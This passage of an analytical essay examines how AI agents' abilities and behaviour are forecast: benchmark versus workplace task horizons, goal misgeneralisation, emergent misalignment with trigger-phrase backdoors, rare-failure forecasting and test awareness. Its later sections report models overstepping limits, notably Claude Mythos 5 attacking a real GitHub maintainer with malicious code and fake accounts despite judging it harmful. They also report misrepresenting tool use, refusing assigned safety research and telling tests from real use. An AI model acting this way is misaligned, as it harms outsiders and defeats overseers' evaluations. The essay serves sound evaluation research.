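Automatic checking isn't sufficient, though, because the few good ideas left in a heavily optimised program are hard to find even when they are easy to test. In July 2026 METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that six models each got up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress,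 while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR roughly estimates that people needed 16 hours of work for each 1%, most of it spent on ideas that failed, so the better agents did the equivalent of two or three days' work.

Even the ranking of the leading agents can depend on the software environment they run in. ShellBench tests agents on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts, and is built from records of real interactions with AI agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment and lost to it in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the first and 38.1% in the second. A company that picks an agent by its benchmark rank may therefore pick the wrong one for its own software.

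### What OpenAI's agents do at work

OpenAI has begun to measure how agents perform on its own staff's work, rather than on benchmarks. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

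Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The second and fourth figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the same data. The pattern doesn't fit neatly with the idea that agents do best where a program can check the result. Inference code is software, which benchmarks suggest agents are good at writing, but it has to work within a large existing system, and its faults may show up only under heavy use.

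These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and those choices change over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks are delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of run-monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks, and researchers delegate nothing else. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If its share grows to three fifths, the overall rate rises to 57%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task.

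The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives reason to take this seriously. In January, agents spent most of their output on research and infrastructure code. By August, there had been notable growth in technical help and run monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. But researchers were also handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the overall rate. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this downward effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

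OpenAI could remove much of the first effect by calculating the success rate separately for each kind of work and weighting the average by March's proportions throughout. That wouldn't correct for researchers' choices of which tasks to hand over within each kind. A researcher who has learned which bugs an agent can fix will give it those bugs, and nobody records the ones the researcher kept.

The scoring is uncertain too. In the September data, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out unresolved cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. A classifier could count such work as a success.

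### Naam's critique

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argued that figures like these refute forecasts built on benchmarks. He compared task lengths at 80% success instead of the more common 50%. By his calculation, agents reach 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as high, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario more than 100 times as high. He also argued that the gap is widening.

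The benchmark side of this comparison is partly an extrapolation. Naam took models' scores on Epoch AI's combined index and applied a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points, which gives about 8.8 hours for OpenAI. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that figure would lower the ratio from 33 to 15, though newer models have presumably passed four hours.

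Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools the agents used. This adjustment works against his own conclusion, since it narrows the gap, but some such correction is necessary. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours on well-posed tasks and a success curve like METR's, with a β of 0.6, has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. If 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks, which it can do only on tasks of up to about 1.2 minutes. Its measured 50% horizon falls much less, from two hours to 66 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

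So the 80% horizon at work is very sensitive to the share of bad tasks, which nobody knows precisely. Naam acknowledges the uncertainty and says it does not change his conclusions much. That seems right for the existence of a gap, but the exact ratio deserves less confidence.

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's type of curve through the two points, we get:

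| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16-minute result matches Naam's figure partly by luck, because he corrected for impossible tasks and this calculation doesn't. The table also helps explain why he found such slow growth. Over seven months, the horizon at work barely grew at 80% success, but at 50% it grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark horizons.

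The second row is much less reliable than the first. October's 50% horizon lies within the range of the data, while the 80% horizon requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would have been 2.3 hours instead of 2.2, but the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16.

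### Two replies

One reply to Naam is that METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long the work would take its own people. Someone who knows the code can be much faster. Naam grants that the difference could be as much as tenfold, and a tenfold difference would reduce ratios of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

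The tenfold difference is an upper estimate, and it probably doesn't apply equally to tasks of every length. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to learn how a program works. A repair that takes an insider 15 minutes then takes the newcomer nine times as long, but a 40-hour project takes only 5% longer. If so, this reply explains much of the gap at 80% success, where the tasks are short, but little of it for week-long projects.

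The other reply is that a constant gap only delays the trend. If benchmark horizons are k times as long as real ones and double every D months, real horizons reach any given length later by

$$\text{delay} = D\,\log_2 k$$

With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of 18 months, and a 3.3-fold gap is a delay of six months. Naam himself notes that even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet test likewise lagged by about five years but kept rising.

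The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that k stays the same, which Naam disputes. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real ones every five months, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. But a widening gap in OpenAI's data could come from researchers assigning harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the agents' abilities may not be lagging.

### A doubling time means little without the slope

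Even if the doubling time carried over exactly, it would not determine how fast success improves on a given job, because success may fall more or less steeply with task length in that job than on the benchmark. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

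Longer tasks were only slightly harder. Where models succeed on 60% of tasks, they succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. On METR's curve, the same increase in length lowers success from 60% to 27%.

Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks. Yet between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% to 70%. If success had fallen with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the same doubling time would have raised it to 94%. When success falls this slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in success corresponds to a huge gain in task length, so the doubling time suggests a more dramatic improvement than workers would notice.

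The study has selection effects because it included only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, and it tested written responses to self-contained requests. Success also fell significantly with task length in about half of the job families but showed no clear relation to length in the others. A slope measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how success changes with length in, say, legal work.

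### How to find out whether the gap is constant

The direct test would give several generations of agents the same two sets of tasks, one from a benchmark and one from real work, and fit

$$\log(\text{real horizon}) = a + c\,\log(\text{benchmark horizon})$$

If c is 1, the ratio is constant and the delay formula applies, but if c is below 1, the gap grows. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months at both success rates, the OpenAI estimates above imply a c of about 0.7 at 50% success and about 0.2 at 80%. However, those estimates come from agents whose tasks kept changing.

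A company could keep the tasks fixed by drawing them at random from all its researchers' work, including the work they would normally keep for themselves. The same kind of expert should time both sets of tasks, which would settle how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. Other experts could judge the results without knowing which agent or person produced them. They could also check months later whether code was still in use. Older agents would have to repeat the tasks alongside newer agents, so that a change in the judges' standards was not mistaken for a change in ability.

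Such a test would take time, because with doubling times of 3.6 months and 5 months, the ratio changes by less than a factor of two in a year, and a single horizon estimate for a leading model can easily be off by that much. Meanwhile, the real tasks become less useful for testing as the software around them changes and their solutions enter training data.

The answer matters more for some forecasts than for others. OpenAI's agents had a horizon of 2.2 hours at 50% success in October 2026. They would take 15 months to succeed on half of the week-long tasks that its researchers give them if the real horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, the benchmark's pace, and 21 months if it doubles every five. To reach 80% success on such tasks, starting from 16 minutes, they would take 26 months at the benchmark's pace and about 11 years at the pace in the table.

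## Predicting a model's behaviour in unfamiliar settings

An agent that can do a week's work can also do things nobody asked for. Success rates measure what a model can do, but what it will do in a new setting depends on the goal it learned in training. "Goal" here means the outcome a model's actions tend to bring about, whether or not the model wants anything. Good behaviour in training is usually compatible with several goals, which can lead to different actions in a new setting.

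### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

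The rewards in training had never distinguished getting the coin from going right, so the agent's goal was underdetermined, as the curve was in the earlier example. Suppose an observer considers both goals equally likely. Both predict the same behaviour on training levels, so watching 100,000 such levels leaves the odds at one to one. Now suppose that when the coin is moved, an agent that seeks it gets it 95% of the time, and an agent that just runs right bumps into it 55% of the time. A miss is nine times as likely from the second agent (45% against 5%), so a single miss shifts the odds to nine to one in favour of going right.

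Agents often bump into the coin by chance. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and would run right past it. Its slightly higher rate may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Even after someone moves the coin, more than one goal fits the agent's behaviour. The agent could have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level or simply going right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the second explanation.

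### Failure of ability and failure of aim

An agent that falls into the lava lacks ability, whereas one that runs skilfully past the coin is capable but has the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's moves, one that averages over agents pursuing some reward and one that averages over fixed rules for acting that have no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but its moves are still more probable under the first explanation.

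An incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong aim can use its skill to do harm. The two failures also need different remedies. Practice on harder obstacles would help the agent that falls into lava, but it would only make the agent with the wrong aim better at running past the coin.

Which goal an agent learns depends partly on its inductive bias. In another of these experiments, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When it was later offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training didn't specify which. In a third game, the agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent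 still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

More varied training helps if it varies the relevant feature. CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so the obstacles changed each time while the coin stayed in the same position. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze was harder to correct, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

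The researchers knew which feature to vary in these games because they had created the ambiguity on purpose, but nobody has a list of the ambiguities in a language model's training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of extra training can change a language model's behaviour in settings that seem unrelated to that training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers, meaning ones its developers did not intend, about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

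When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the misaligned answers almost disappeared, even though the code was the same. So the model apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, not just a coding habit. In a third version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

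The damage from narrow fine-tuning is broad, but it affects some questions more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found a moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to that activity on the training prompts and on the test questions.

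A request for code and a question about the future of humanity are far apart in topic but can be close in the internal representation that the fine-tuning changes. A developer who measured distance by topic would have expected the model's answer to the question to be safe. Measuring distance in the internal representation might have revealed the risk, but outsiders can't do this for most leading models.

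### From a thousand tests to a billion uses

Sometimes the setting stays the same and only the number of uses grows. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million uses. The chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests is about 0.1%, but it should occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

A clean test record does not rule out rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance that it never appears in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n, which falls below 5% only when r is above about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean three million cases in a billion uses.

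Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying with it. The method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that a response shows the behaviour, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful response.
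2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, among the highest scores. Fit that line.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, where S = 1/n. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

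Solving for p gives a power law:

$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) = c\,n^{1/a}$$

where c is a constant and a is negative. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. If the worst query in 100 has a one-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance, that fraction is three quarters:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
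|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

With one response per query, the first 1,000 tests would almost certainly have shown nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method fitted a normal curve to all the scores. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, so typical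 queries are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones.

They also tested whether standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical or sales assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to two-option questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases where developers most need a forecast, when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the other.

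These are good results for extrapolating by a factor of up to 900. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the straight line that far. The method also assumes the queries a model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users take it into new settings.

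### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make their tests more realistic by using what users actually write. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. The share of these new responses that are bad is the forecast of how often the new model will respond badly after release. OpenAI checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

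Misbehaviour rates often change little from one version to the next, so a forecast that assumes no change will often be accurate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the announcement, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with that assumption. The replay method was better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. It was better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and developers most need a forecast when a rate is about to change.

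The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the change in what users wrote from one version to the next did not make the forecasts much less accurate.

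A bigger change in the conversations increased the error somewhat more. When OpenAI replayed public conversations from a collection called WildChat instead of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is still a mild shift, because both collections contain people's chats with an AI model. The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and because it replays old conversations, it can't show what a model will do with tools or access that no earlier model had.

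### When the setting is new

A model's failure rate in familiar settings puts no upper limit on its failure rate in a new one, just as a classifier's error rate on daytime photographs puts no upper limit on its error rate at night. An average over many settings can also hide a high rate in one of them. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests because of a configuration mistake, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A search that sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for close review found no other case as severe. But all four incidents came from tests built by a single partner, so the average over millions of other transcripts would be a poor estimate of the risk in another test of that kind.

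If a model's responses depend on whether the input looks like a test, moving from testing to real use is a distribution shift, even if the tasks are otherwise identical.

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 label conversations as tests or real use, it labelled almost all of the traditional, mostly synthetic tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of the cases it labelled as real and in none of the others. Traditional tests would show almost no misbehaviour, while replayed conversations would show a rate of 9.49%, close to the true rate of 9.46% in real use.

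A real model's behaviour may not follow its labels so closely, but the example shows why replaying real conversations is useful even when it adds no new kinds of task. Agents are harder to test this way because a single run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools. At first, an automated judge comparing simulated runs with real ones mistook the simulated runs for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing, after the imitating model was given access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls.

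A model may behave better in a test than it would in use if it treats the task as a test of its conduct. It may behave worse if it treats its surroundings as a simulation, where nobody real would be harmed. A test in July 2026 showed that a model can also mistake real surroundings for a simulation.

### What Claude Mythos 5 said and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute runs such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 found a real, unrelated software project on GitHub. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. In its working notes, the model had described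 the maintainer as a simulated "persona".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that false belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Starting from each version, they let the model continue the task, with simulated tools and no internet access, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

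With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run even with all 16. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model kept attacking even after its answers became correct, so a false belief does not fully explain the attacks. Five other models also frequently attacked when they said that an attack would harm a real person. The gap between what models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

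The written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for Claude in 90% of its answers as evidence that the maintainer was an invention, even though many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. In 12% of answers it cited the date being 2026, though that was the correct year. All 15 kinds of bad argument that the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that would allow the attack to continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped to finish tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to the training.

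A question takes one response, while the attack came late in a long and difficult task. Training that produced good answers in the first setting doesn't necessarily produce good actions in the second. This is a problem for any safety test made of questions, including the two-option questions that Jones and colleagues used. Such a test may predict very accurately how a model will answer similar questions but be of little use for predicting what it will do as an agent.

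### Zero attacks for different reasons

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 new simulated challenges, each with a chance to attack an outsider, and ran eight models on them:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
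| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's attack on a real GitHub project during a test was repeatable. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

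The last column matters as much as the middle one. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because something blocked it. That looks more like a lack of ability than better goals, and a forecaster who took its zero as good conduct would have been surprised by its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's zero is more encouraging, but it comes from 300 runs, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 1%, or higher if runs of the same challenge tend to have the same outcome.

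The comparison is complicated by differences in how often the models recognised that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not carry over to real systems. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

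### Do more capable models generalise better?

One reason for optimism is that a more capable language model might infer what its developers would want in a setting they never considered, because its training text is full of what people think about hacking, consent and fair play. By contrast, nothing in a CoinRun agent's training could have indicated that its designers cared about the coin. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a few thousand bad examples worsens a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, lends this optimism some support, since good examples might improve behaviour just as widely.

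Some of the evidence fits. The later Anthropic models in the table are both capable and much better behaved than Mythos 5. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, four leading models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research, and the researchers confirmed no case of sabotage. (Two of the models often refused to do the research at all, which is a different way of not doing what the developers want.)

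On the other side, attempts became more common as models became more capable, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model can overcome obstacles that stopped a weaker one, so it will do more harm unless its aim also improves. Even that improvement may not be enough. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview, an earlier model, its best-aligned so far and also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage is one and a half times as great.

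More capable models probably do understand better what people want. But Mythos 5 already understood this well enough to identify the attack as harmful and out of scope. Its judgement didn't reliably guide its actions, and greater capability doesn't obviously fix that.

It would help to run the newer models on challenges that they can't recognise as tests. Given the fall from 60% to below 1%, they could have learned not to attack outsiders at all, or only not to attack them during tests. Either way, they would behave the same on every test they recognise, just as getting the coin and going right led to the same behaviour on every training level.
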